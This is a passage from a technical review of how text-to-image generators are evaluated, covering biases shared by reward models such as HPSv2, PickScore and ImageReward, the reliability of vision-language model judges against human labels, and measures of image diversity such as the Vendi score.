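| ImageReward | 52 | 62 | 48 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 55 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 54 | 51 |

A tie counts as an error, which may hurt GPT-5 in particular because it graded each picture on a four-point scale.

Su and colleagues had already found that HPSv2 and PickScore do no better than chance at judging where objects are. Here, though, both models scored far below the 50 percent or so that guessing would give, so something about the typical picture must raise its score. With a cockroach and a cat, the reason could be that cats are nicer to look at. That explanation is less convincing for objects such as a bean bag and a chair, yet PickScore did just as badly on those.

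On the animal pairs, HPSv2 was wrong 75 percent of the time and PickScore 68 percent, so both must have been wrong on at least 43 percent of the pairs. If their errors were independent within this set, both would be wrong on 51 percent. Both models are usually wrong about this kind of picture, so PickScore is a poor check on HPSv2 here even if their errors aren't correlated from pair to pair.

Roy and colleagues trained their own scoring model on 12,000 pairs from the benchmark, and it chose the correct picture in 91 to 98 percent of the annotated pairs. Training can reduce the error, but the test pairs were built the same way as the training pairs. On TIFA160, a separate test of agreement with human ratings, the new model reached 68.4 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for VQAScore.

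### More detail than the prompt asked for

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that reward models undervalue richly detailed pictures. They took 800 short prompts and had a language model add details such as texture and lighting. Six generators then made pictures from both versions of each prompt. For all six generators, the detailed pictures had lower average scores from CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The aesthetic predictor, which never receives the prompt, scored them higher.

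Their explanation is that CLIP rewards a close match in both directions. A picture loses points if it leaves out something in the prompt, but also if it contains a lot that the prompt doesn't mention. They express this with the following approximation:

CLIP score ≈ S / √(T × (S + E))

T is the amount of information in the prompt, S is the amount the picture shares with it, and E is the extra information in the picture. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture includes all of them. With 5 units of extra detail, the score is 4 / √(4 × 9), or about 0.67. With 12 units, it falls to 4 / √(4 × 16), or 0.50, although the picture still shows everything in the prompt. Ba and colleagues don't derive the formula from CLIP's actual calculation, so it is best understood as an analogy.

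They propose to measure S / T instead, the share of the prompt that the picture contains. It equals 1 in both examples, so extra detail doesn't lower the score. They trained a version of CLIP to approximate S / T and called its output the ICT score. A second model, HP, scores the picture without using the prompt, and multiplying the two scores gives a combined reward.

The evidence for the bias is stronger for ImageReward than for HPSv2. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the added detail lowered the ImageReward score from 0.188 to −0.078. The HPSv2 score fell by only 0.001 on five of the six generators, about a tenth of the standard deviation that Zhang, Shen and colleagues found among pictures from one fine-tuned generator.

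Another test by Ba and colleagues suggests the opposite. They compared detailed pictures with pictures that users of PickScore's web application had preferred. The detailed picture scored higher 75 percent of the time with PickScore, 72 percent with HPSv2, and 58 percent with ImageReward. However, the detailed pictures came from a newer generator, so they may have been better in other ways.

ICT and HP chose the detailed picture every time, but this is weak evidence that they judge detail well. In their training data, the top-ranked pictures all came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the models could have learned to recognize that generator's style. The ranking also assumed that people would prefer the detailed pictures.

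A human study gives better support for HP. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo tuned on HP had a win rate of 70.9 percent against its base model and 61.7 percent against a version tuned on PickScore. HP therefore seems to be a useful training reward, whether or not the explanation about detail is right.

### Vivid colors and crowded scenes

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture, to compare nine reward models as sources of training data and as judges. For each prompt, an inpainting model generated 16 candidates. A reward model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the inpainting model to prefer the best. They repeated this with each reward model, then scored the results with all nine and with GPT-4.

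The table shows some of the results for BrushNet, one of the two inpainting models, on the EditBench test set. Each row uses its own scale.

| Judge | Before training | Trained on PickScore's choices | Trained on HPSv2's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 23.08 | 22.93 | 23.74 |
| HPSv3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| ImageReward | −1.30 | −1.36 | 0.13 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 5.45 | 5.50 |
| PickScore | 20.62 | 20.73 | 20.73 |
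| UnifiedReward | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 57.7 |

HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all scored the model trained on HPSv2's choices higher than the one trained on PickScore's, although ImageReward scored the two almost equally on BrushBench. GPT-4 graded the model trained on PickScore's choices higher. The gap in its grades is fairly small on EditBench, where repeated gradings of BrushNet had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The gap is more convincing on BrushBench, where GPT-4 gave 82.7 to the model trained on PickScore's choices and 79.9 to the one trained on HPSv2's, and repeated gradings varied by only about 0.4.

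Shen and colleagues suspected that the reward models share biases. They left out three reward models that had proved unreliable as judges and counted how often the remaining six ranked each trained model first or second. The BrushNet model trained on HPSv2's choices ranked in the top two in 4 of 12 evaluations. FLUX.1 Fill, the second inpainting model, did so in 9 of 12 when trained on the same choices. Both counts include two evaluations by HPSv2 itself, and without these they fall to 2 of 10 and 7 of 10.

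On FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 also gave its highest grades to the model trained on HPSv2's choices. That model's success may be real, so the count alone is not evidence of a shared bias. A stronger sign of shared bias appeared when the researchers used more training data chosen by HPSv2. Scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor improved, but GPT-4's grades dropped considerably in the later stages.

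In sample pictures, training on HPSv2's choices gave BrushNet overly bright light, crowded detail and unnatural colors, while training on PickScore's choices led to dimmer, plainer pictures. HPSv2 seems to have pushed BrushNet too far because its pictures were already vivid. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, which had more to gain from becoming more vivid.

In the follow-up paper *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the training data of the two reward models. They had GPT-4 grade 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In HPSv2's data, the pictures people chose scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for color. In PickScore's data, no difference exceeded 0.25 points.

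This could plausibly explain HPSv2's bias, but it doesn't explain why PickScore would favor dim pictures, since a difference near zero should lead to no preference. PickScore may be neutral and look biased only in comparison with HPSv2. Either way, the two reward models have the same CLIP backbone but score color differently, so a shared backbone doesn't guarantee a shared bias.

Shen and colleagues also averaged the rankings of all nine reward models. This made training more robust, but Yuan and colleagues later found that averaging did not prevent reward hacking. When Yuan's group trained FLUX.1 Fill with CaPO, which combines the reward models differently, eight of the nine public scores were lower than with the averaged rankings, while GPT-4's grade rose from 87.6 to 88.5. We would expect this if the nine models share a bias.

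All of this depends on GPT-4 being a better judge than the reward models, and its advantage is modest. On 500 pairs, it agreed with volunteers 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for HPSv2, 80 for both PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, and 77 for ImageReward.

### What would ImageReward reveal about a generator trained on HPSv2?

When Ba and colleagues optimized HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, ImageReward rose from 0.955 to 1.065, slightly more than when they optimized ImageReward itself (1.056). PickScore fell from 22.034 to 22.000. Holding out ImageReward seems sensible here, because its backbone and annotators differ from HPSv2's. A researcher who did so would conclude that training had worked, but would be less sure with PickScore as the held-out reward.

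Using ImageReward to check a model optimized against HPSv2 would almost certainly fail to detect the change in race. Optimizing HPSv2 makes most non-White subjects White, and ImageReward ranks White subjects highest, so the held-out score would probably rise. This is an inference from two separate results, not a direct measurement. PickScore would be unlikely to help, because it shows no opposing preference. Counting the subjects of each apparent race before and after training would reveal the problem directly.

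Sexualized content is mainly a risk when PickScore is the training reward. If it appeared during optimization of HPSv2, ImageReward might not be a reliable check, because optimizing ImageReward also increased such content more for women than for men on one generator.

ImageReward is more useful against pictures that are typical but wrong. On the 300 annotated animal pairs, HPSv2 was right on about 75 and ImageReward on about 156. Even if ImageReward was right on all 75 pairs that HPSv2 got right, it must also have been right on 81 of the roughly 225 that HPSv2 got wrong. It therefore detected between 36 and 69 percent of HPSv2's errors. The same calculation for PickScore gives 9 to 43 percent. These are ordinary pictures, though, and the rates could be worse for pictures optimized against HPSv2.

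ImageReward would probably miss garish color in pictures from a model trained on HPSv2's choices. When BrushNet was trained this way, its ImageReward scores on EditBench rose sharply and kept rising with more training data, while GPT-4's grades fell. ImageReward would also be poor at detecting a lack of detail, because it tends to score plainer pictures higher. It would probably do somewhat better with bent objects and extra limbs, since it scored the clean picture higher in about two thirds of Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and flawed pictures.

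### Could the shared tendencies be real human taste?

A tendency that these reward models share is arguably not a mistake if people have it too. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from human choices, so if they all give higher scores to vivid pictures, people may like vivid pictures. The term b in the earlier model would then be part of true quality, and the rise it causes in the held-out reward would reflect a real improvement.

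This reply works best for color, because the annotators behind HPSv2 did tend to choose brighter and more colorful pictures. But the users behind PickScore did not, so the taste may belong to one group of annotators or one set of pictures. Someone who picks the more colorful of two ordinary pictures also doesn't necessarily want the color turned up much further. The reply therefore explains the source of HPSv2's bias but doesn't justify what happens under strong optimization.

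Users' taste may also explain some of the sexualized content, since PickScore learned from pictures that anonymous users chose. Such content is still a poor result for someone who asked for a picture of a woman holding a book.

The reply is harder to assess for race because the audit did not ask people to rate the matched pictures. Annotators may well have favored White faces, but CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, still turned 36 percent of non-White subjects White. The link between scores and employment statistics also looks more like an association learned from captioned pictures than a judgment about which picture is better. Even if the preference is real, someone whose picture already shows a Black doctor has no reason to see a change of race as an improvement in quality.

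The human results of the prototypicality study don't rule out the reply as fully as they seem to. Roy and colleagues told the annotators to judge only whether a picture matched the prompt, and to ignore how attractive or typical it looked. Their answers show that people can see the error, but not that people would prefer the cockroach. Human votes, like reward models, may favor an attractive picture over a correct one. Taste could therefore explain the low results of HPSv2 and PickScore, which learned from choices that mixed looks with prompt matching, but not those of CLIPScore, which did about as badly without learning from any such choices. Even if taste is the cause, a researcher who uses HPSv2 or PickScore to check whether pictures still follow their prompts can be misled.

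If Ba and colleagues are right, the finding about detail contradicts the reply, because the reward models are penalizing something that people like. But Ba and colleagues' human study compared tuned generators, not the plain and detailed pictures that the reward models had scored. A more direct test of whether the reward models are repeating human taste or making a mistake of their own would be to show people those pictures, and the matched pictures from the demographic audit, and ask only which one they prefer.

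## Does a different kind of automatic judge give a fairer measure?

A held-out reward model can't be used to detect a bias it shares with the training reward, so researchers often hold out a different kind of judge. If the training reward relies on an object detector, they might use a vision-language model (VLM) to check whether the picture matches its prompt. Such a judge should make different mistakes, but these can still distort a comparison between two generators if they are more common on one generator's pictures than on the other's.

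### One comparison, three verdicts

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared two ways of getting more correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first used a public version of the model trained with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward. The second used best-of-16 sampling from the base model, where a VLM (InternVL3.5-8B) picked the picture it rated most likely to match the prompt.

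The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording but ask for new combinations or new objects. About a fifth of them specify a position, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Bhatnagar used two automatic judges:

- The detector judge applies GenEval's rules with a different object detector, but keeps the color classifier from the training reward.
- The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about the objects, counts, colors and positions in the prompt.

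Three people also labeled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. For each prompt they judged one best-of-16 picture and one picture from the trained generator, 796 in all. A picture counted as correct only if it got everything in the prompt right.

| Judge | Best-of-16 correct | Trained generator correct | Lead of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 points |
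| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 points |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 points |

Training's lead over best-of-16 is almost twice as large with the detector judge as with human judges, while the VLM judge scores best-of-16 very slightly higher. A researcher with only one of these automatic judges could have concluded that training was far better or that it made no difference, depending on the judge.

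### From pass rates to the reported gap

People called 280 of the best-of-16 pictures correct and 118 wrong. They called 302 of the trained generator's pictures correct and 96 wrong. A judge's total is the number of pictures it passes, including both correct and wrong ones.

The detector judge passed 78.9 percent of the correct best-of-16 pictures but 89.7 percent of the correct pictures from the trained generator. It also passed 13.6 and 9.4 percent of the wrong ones. This gives:

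best-of-16: 221 correct + 16 wrong = 237 passed

trained generator: 271 correct + 9 wrong = 280 passed

The trained generator leads by 43 prompts out of 398, or 10.8 points. If the judge had passed correct best-of-16 pictures at the same rate as correct pictures from the trained generator, about 30 more best-of-16 pictures would have passed, and the lead would have shrunk to about 3 points.

The VLM judge passed 95.0 percent of the correct pictures from both sources, so it was fair in that respect. But it also passed 34.7 percent of the wrong best-of-16 pictures, compared with 18.8 percent of the trained generator's wrong pictures:

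best-of-16: 266 correct + 41 wrong = 307 passed

trained generator: 287 correct + 18 wrong = 305 passed

At the lower error rate, the VLM judge would have accepted about 22 wrong best-of-16 pictures instead of 41. The trained generator would then have led by about 4 points.

Even a judge that treats both sources equally usually reports too small a gap. If it passes a share s of all correct pictures and a share f of all wrong ones, then:

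reported gap = (s − f) × true gap

With s at 0.95 and f at 0.19, a true gap of 5.5 points becomes 4.2. As long as s is larger than f, error rates that are the same for both sources can shrink a gap but can't reverse it.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. From the counts above, the VLM judge agreed with people on 89 percent of the 796 pictures and the detector judge on 86 percent, but only the VLM judge got the direction of the gap wrong.

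### Why did the detector judge favor the trained generator?

Most of the detector judge's unevenness comes from color. Its color check rejected 14.3 percent of the correct best-of-16 pictures but 6.6 percent of the trained generator's correct pictures. The check uses the same classifier as the training reward, so the generator may have learned to produce colors that this classifier recognizes easily.

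Bhatnagar tested that explanation by replacing the classifier with SigLIP, a network trained elsewhere. On prompts that mention colors, the difference in pass rates for correct pictures fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points, and in a second set of pictures it fell from 23.1 to 12.6. The shared classifier therefore explains at most part of the bias. The rest may come from the shared procedure of finding an object before naming its color. The trained generator's objects were smaller on average, so the detector judge was not simply rewarding objects that are easier to find.

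The detector judge's main error was undercounting the untrained generator's good pictures. It accepted fewer of the trained generator's wrong pictures than of the wrong best-of-16 pictures, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

This also affects ordinary before-and-after comparisons. On a subset of 80 prompts, one labeler also judged a random picture from the base model. A rule requiring a picture to pass both automatic judges accepted 90 percent of the trained generator's correct pictures but only 78 percent of the base model's. On these prompts, the measured gain from training would be about 22 points under that rule, compared with about 19 based on the labeler's judgments.

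GenEval itself was more uneven. On the 258 prompts whose objects the reward can recognize, the reward as computed in the training code passed 85.6 percent of the trained generator's correct pictures but only 61.8 percent of the correct best-of-16 pictures. The trained generator's lead was 16.7 points by this measure and 5.8 points according to human judges. A large rise in GenEval after training on GenEval can therefore reflect a real improvement but exaggerate its size.

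### Why did the VLM judge favor best-of-16?

A VLM had already chosen each best-of-16 picture over 15 others. When none was correct, it would tend to choose one whose mistake it had failed to detect. Bhatnagar argues that another VLM often misses the same mistake.

Suppose a VLM selector accepts 5 percent of wrong pictures, and the generator draws 16 independent pictures that are all wrong. The chance that the selector accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent. A judge that makes exactly the same errors as the selector will accept the chosen picture 56 percent of the time, while a judge with the same error rate but unrelated errors will accept it 5 percent of the time. The observed 34.7 percent can't be placed on this scale, because nobody knows the VLM judge's error rate on unselected pictures for the same prompts.

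The selector and the VLM judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, so Bhatnagar tried two more judges, but neither changing the model family nor using a larger model removed the bias. Idefics3-8B, from another family, passed 32.2 percent of the wrong pictures from best-of-16 and 17.7 percent of those from the trained generator. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times as large as the original judge, passed 33.1 percent and 14.6 percent.

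With Idefics3 as the judge, the trained generator led by 3.8 points, fairly close to the human result. But Idefics3 was also less likely to recognize correct best-of-16 pictures, and this second error partly canceled the first, so the close match doesn't show that its judgments were accurate.

Another possible explanation is the type of prompt. On the 79 prompts that specify a position, people put the trained generator ahead of best-of-16 by 29 prompts, while the VLM judge put it ahead by only 5. On the other 319, people and the VLM judge both put best-of-16 ahead by 7. In this set of pictures, all of the VLM judge's error in measuring the gap between the two methods came from position prompts.

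About 40 of the 118 wrong best-of-16 pictures were for position prompts, compared with only 11 of the 96 wrong pictures from the trained generator. A VLM that is poor at checking positions would therefore pass more wrong best-of-16 pictures even if selection had no effect. This explanation is probably incomplete, because position prompts accounted for only a little over half of the VLM judge's error in the second set of pictures.

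Using a selector from another family doesn't settle this question either. When Gemma-3-12B chose the pictures instead of InternVL3.5-8B, best-of-16 fell by 3.2 points according to the VLM judge. It also fell by 2.1 points when both automatic judges had to agree, so most of the drop may have come from Gemma choosing worse pictures.

### A rule for choosing judges

The results suggest that a judge tends to favor the trained generator when it works like the training reward, and the selected pictures when it works like the selector. Two systems can work alike because they use a similar procedure, even when their networks come from different developers. The evidence for bias toward the trained generator is stronger, because the detector judge's bias also appears when the comparison is with random base pictures, and it persists with a different color classifier.

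An ordinary cross-reward evaluation may have no selector. A VLM could then be a reasonable check on a generator trained with a detector, provided nobody used a similar VLM to choose the checkpoint. A VLM judge is a less obvious choice when the training reward is itself built on a VLM, as HPSv3, UnifiedReward and Arena's reward model are. Bhatnagar didn't test that case, but the rule suggests that the judge would favor the trained generator.

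Combining judges doesn't necessarily cancel their errors. Before generating any test pictures, Bhatnagar decided to count a picture as correct only if both judges passed it. This rule rejected most incorrect pictures, but a correct picture still failed whenever the detector judge wrongly rejected it. On the 796 pictures, the rule gave a lead of 10.1 points, almost the same as the detector judge alone.

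Averaging the gaps measured by the detector judge and the VLM judge doesn't reliably match the human result, because the two judges' errors need not be equal in size and so may not cancel. On the first set of pictures, the average was 5.2 points, close to the human 5.5. On the second set, it was only 3.4 points (10.3 from the detector judge and −3.5 from the VLM judge), while people found a lead of 6.5.

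### How many ordinary pictures is one trained picture worth?

Bhatnagar mainly asked how many pictures the base model must draw before the best of them is as likely to be correct as one picture from the trained generator. The answer is 7.5 when both judges must agree and the selector has access to their verdicts. No real selector has that access, and with the VLM selector even 32 pictures were not enough.

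People disagreed with the figure of 7.5. For each prompt, they judged the picture that this ideal selector would choose from eight. The automatic judges passed 68.8 percent of the selected pictures and 66.8 percent of new pictures from the trained generator, a 2-point lead for the selected pictures. People accepted 69.8 percent of the selected pictures and 79.1 percent of the trained generator's, which puts the selected pictures 9.3 points behind. The main cause was again that the automatic judges rejected correct pictures from the trained generator.

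The average combines very different results. The selected pictures were as good as the trained generator's when the prompt didn't specify a position, but 48 points behind when it did. In a later test, a person looked through up to eight pictures from the base generator for each position prompt and found a correct one for 52 percent of the prompts. A single picture from the trained generator was correct for 92 percent.

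Training therefore seems to have taught the generator layouts that the base model rarely produces. In another experiment consistent with this, the trained generator ran only the first 8 of 40 denoising steps, which set the coarse arrangement, and the base model finished the picture. This kept 89 percent of the gain. Within 128 tries, the trained generator solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and failed on 3 that the base model solved. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20 prompts but still failed on the other 10.

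### How certain are these results?

Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human comparisons, and most pictures have only one label. When two people judged the same picture, they agreed 98 times out of 100 in one check and 93 times out of 100 in another. That is unusually high for image evaluation, but the labelers were following written rules to answer a narrow question.

The question was whether a picture matched its prompt, so the results don't measure which picture people would prefer. The aesthetic predictor and PickScore scored the best-of-16 and trained pictures about equally, though neither is a reliable measure of human taste. By one estimate, the trained generator's pictures were less varied than the base model's, with 32 pictures for the same prompt amounting to 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 from the base model.

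In the first set, the human gap of 5.5 points has a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 10.3. Both automatic judges differed significantly from people before correction for multiple tests. After a Holm correction, which raises p-values to account for running several tests, only the VLM judge's difference remained significant. The p-values for the human gap and the detector judge's difference both rose to 0.08.

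The second set of pictures supports the human result, because Bhatnagar settled on the analysis before drawing them. The VLM judge again made a large error on this set, of 10.1 points. The detector judge exaggerated the gap by 3.8 points, which could be chance. Its uneven recognition of correct pictures is better established, because that result survived correction for multiple testing within its own group of tests.

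The human labels cover only one base model and GenEval-style prompts. The automatic judges disagreed in the same way on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev. The detector judge put the trained version 9.2 points ahead, while the VLM judge put it 0.3 points behind. Nobody labeled those images, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate on them.

### How often do VLM judges agree with people?

Most tests of VLM judges use pairs of ordinary pictures. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 text-to-image pairs from strong generators, labelled with which picture people preferred. The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human majority. Guessing would give about 50%.

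| Judge | Pictures from different generators | Both pictures from the same generator | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.0 | 59.1 | 64.1 |

The specialized reward models did worse than these VLMs. HPSv3 reached 60.2 percent, PickScore 58.6, HPSv2 54.7 and ImageReward 54.0. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Bhatnagar used as a judge, reached 59.4. The strongest general-purpose VLMs are therefore better judges of modern pictures than the usual held-out rewards, but they still disagree with people on at least a quarter of these pairs.

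Scores are lower on pairs of pictures from the same generator, and pictures from two checkpoints of one training run may differ just as subtly. The scores on pairs from different generators are therefore probably too optimistic for studies of reward training.

Human annotators agreed with each other on 95.3 percent of the pairs, but the way Hu and colleagues chose the pairs widens the gap between people and VLMs. The researchers first had nine VLMs judge each pair in both orders and dropped it if at least 90 percent of the verdicts agreed, which makes the test harder for VLMs. After people labeled the rest, the researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which raises human agreement.

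The first filter also hides the kind of error that matters most here. If all nine VLMs preferred the same bad picture, the filter removed the pair before any person saw it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often all the judges are wrong together, although it can show that a judge is often wrong.

Newer models have not clearly changed the results. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports 75.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same text-to-image pairs, rising to 78.9 when the model also received explicit criteria. *RubricRM* (2026) reports 74.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.5 for GPT-5.4. On another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement rose from 73.9 to 84.8 percent after mismatched pictures and incorrect labels were dealt with, so some of the judges' apparent errors come from faulty data.

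Close pairs remain difficult for automatic judges. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of 3D creations rather than generated pictures, GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 83 percent of pairs, but only 69 percent when the two creations had similar average scores.

Large differences between generators are easier to measure. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that combine several reference pictures, replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as its judge. The same three generators stayed on top, and three others changed places. This is some evidence that the leaders didn't rank highest just because of the choice of judge, although GPT-5.4 used checklists that Gemini had written.

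Agreement between automatic judges and people also varies with the subject of the prompt. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), it was lowest on prompts from WISE, at 47 to 66 percent depending on the judge. WISE is also the benchmark on which GPT-4o graded the HPS-trained Janus-Pro above its base model. GPT-4o agreed with people on only 60.3 percent of all the text-to-image pairs, which weakens the case that HPS training had made that generator better overall.

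### Which faults do VLM judges miss?

An overall preference can hide weaknesses in particular aspects of a picture. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of pictures overall and on six aspects. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.50 for whether the requested objects were present, 0.40 for anatomy, 0.35 for visual artifacts and 0.34 for style. Its overall ratings correlated at 0.46, slightly below PickScore's 0.50. Each pair had only one human rater, so noise in the human ratings lowers all the correlations.

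The same researchers then built simpler tests with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies and bent the joints of half of them into impossible positions. A human evaluator classified 78.2 percent correctly, while GPT-4o got 51.6 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0, about the same as guessing. The VLMs often rejected normal but energetic poses, such as kicking a ball. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help. When judging whether one object was in the stated direction from another, the human scored 99 percent and GPT-4o 75.2.

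These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *WeGenBench* that current open VLMs still can't reliably spot small deformations. This matters because reward training typically produces bent or duplicated limbs, and a VLM that judges anatomy no better than chance can't detect them, however well it recognizes objects.

Liang and colleagues also found that how a VLM is asked to judge pictures can cause errors. When it had to choose the more attractive of two pictures, it sometimes gave inconsistent, made-up faults as reasons for its choice. When it subtracted points for listed flaws, most pictures scored 7 or 8. When it described each picture freely before scoring, it became too critical and sometimes described things that weren't there. Two studies that use the same VLM can therefore judge pictures quite differently if they ask it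 in different ways.

### Why accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't carry over

Researchers usually validate a judge on a random sample of pictures and then use it on pictures that training or selection has changed. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) chose Qwen3-VL-8B by testing it on 2,400 pictures sampled uniformly from nine generators, where its chance-corrected agreement with expert labels was 0.81 (1 is perfect). Bhatnagar's counts for the same model give about 0.77 on the trained generator's pictures and 0.65 on the best-of-16 pictures. The two studies asked different questions, so the 0.81 isn't directly comparable with the other figures. But the drop from 0.77 to 0.65 within Bhatnagar's study shows that a judge's reliability can depend on how the pictures were obtained.

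A judge's scores should be read with even more caution when the judge also supplies the training signal. *Generation Navigator* (2026) uses one VLM reviewer for both training and evaluation, and reports that it agrees with people on about 70.3 percent of non-tied pairs. That supports using the reviewer as a rough guide to quality, but the reviewer isn't an independent check, because training also rewards its choices in the roughly 30 percent of pairs where people disagree with it.

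Ordinary accuracy is still useful. Hu and colleagues used seven VLMs to choose the best of eight candidates, and the VLMs that had agreed with people more often on the benchmark also chose outputs that scored better on other tests. The correlation was above 0.8 for every task and generator. But some of those scores came from automatic metrics, and choosing the best of eight is fairly light optimization.

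Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, checked the selected pictures against human ratings instead. On 300 prompts about particular cultures, a VLM with 4 billion parameters chose pictures barely better than random picks and worse than CLIP's. It picked the first picture shown in 49 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent expected by chance. A VLM with 8 billion parameters had almost no such bias and did better than CLIP. Keeping only choices that stayed the same when the pictures were reordered removed many of the smaller model's bad choices, but mostly discarded good ones when applied to the larger model.

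Researchers can correct a judge's errors without labeling every picture. They can ask people to label a random sample from each generator or selection method, estimate s and f separately for each, and let the judge score the rest. The corrected share of correct pictures is:

share correct = (share passed − f) / (s − f)

For the VLM judge and the best-of-16 pictures, this gives (0.771 − 0.347) / (0.950 − 0.347), or 70.3 percent. That matches the human labels up to rounding because the rates came from those labels. If we use the rates measured on the trained generator's pictures for both sources, best-of-16 comes out at 76.6 percent and the trained generator at 75.9 percent. The two sources are then still in the wrong order after the correction, so each source of pictures needs its own human labels.

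## What do diversity measures catch that scores for single images miss?

A reward model scores one picture at a time. If a generator draws 100 nearly identical pictures for a prompt and each scores 0.9, the average is 0.9, the same as for 100 different pictures that each score 0.9. Replacing a set with copies of its highest-scoring picture even raises the average. This holds for training rewards, held-out rewards and human grades of single pictures, so a more accurate score doesn't help. An evaluator has to compare the pictures with one another to notice the repetition.

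### Why does reward training reduce variety?

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a generator free to produce any distribution of pictures gets the highest average reward by producing only the top-scoring picture for each prompt. The proof assumes that one picture scores above all the others, but the result would hold even if the reward modeled human taste perfectly.

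A KL penalty softens the effect. The best possible generator under such a penalty draws each picture x with probability

p(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses this formula to explain why variety collapses as β shrinks. Suppose the base model draws four very different pictures equally often. One has a reward of 1.0, the other three have 0.9, and people agree with these scores. With β at 0.1, the best picture's share rises from 25 to 48 percent. With β at 0.02, it rises to 98 percent. The average reward has then gone from 0.925 to 0.998, and a perfect held-out score would rise just as much. The user gets a slightly better picture and loses three alternatives that were almost as good.

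Whether a loss of diversity counts as overoptimization depends on the gold standard. It doesn't if the gold standard is the quality of a single picture, but it may well if the gold standard is how useful a set of pictures is to someone choosing among them.

Jena and colleagues saw SDXL's images become less varied after training it on PickScore. For a prompt about an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, the base model's six pictures differed in pose and background. The trained model's six pictures, made from the same seeds, scored highly but had lost that variation.

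Selection can also reduce diversity, without any training. FK steering works on several unfinished pictures at once, copying those with a high predicted reward and dropping the others. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the weight on reward grows, the chance that every surviving candidate is a copy of the best one approaches 100 percent. For a prompt about two colliding viruses, FK steering returned four nearly identical pictures.

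### How do researchers measure variety?

Most measures first use a pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The simplest measure is then the mean pairwise distance. For n pictures it is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

where d is the distance between two pictures' features. The network determines which differences count. CLIP features mostly reflect content and style. LPIPS compares the inner activations of an image-recognition network location by location, so it responds more to texture and layout. DreamSim combines features from CLIP models and from DINO, a network that learned from images without captions, and its developers tuned it to human judgments of similarity. Studies also use different formulas for d, so their diversity figures are rarely comparable.

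The Vendi score estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs, with 1 for a picture compared with itself. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues gives numbers λ₁ to λₙ that add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where a λ of zero contributes nothing. For two identical pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the sum comes to ln 2, and the score is 2. The table gives this and three other cases, taking distance as 1 minus similarity.

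| Four pictures | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Every pair has a similarity of ⅓ | ½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Wholly distinct | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same mean distance, but only the Vendi score shows that one of the sets contains just two distinct pictures. The Vendi score can be at most n, the number of pictures in the set, so the sets being compared need to be the same size.

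Precision and recall compare the generated pictures with a reference set. Around each reference picture, the evaluator draws a ball in feature space that reaches its k-th nearest neighbor in the same set, and then does the same around each generated picture:

precision = share of generated pictures inside at least one reference ball

recall = share of reference pictures inside at least one generated ball

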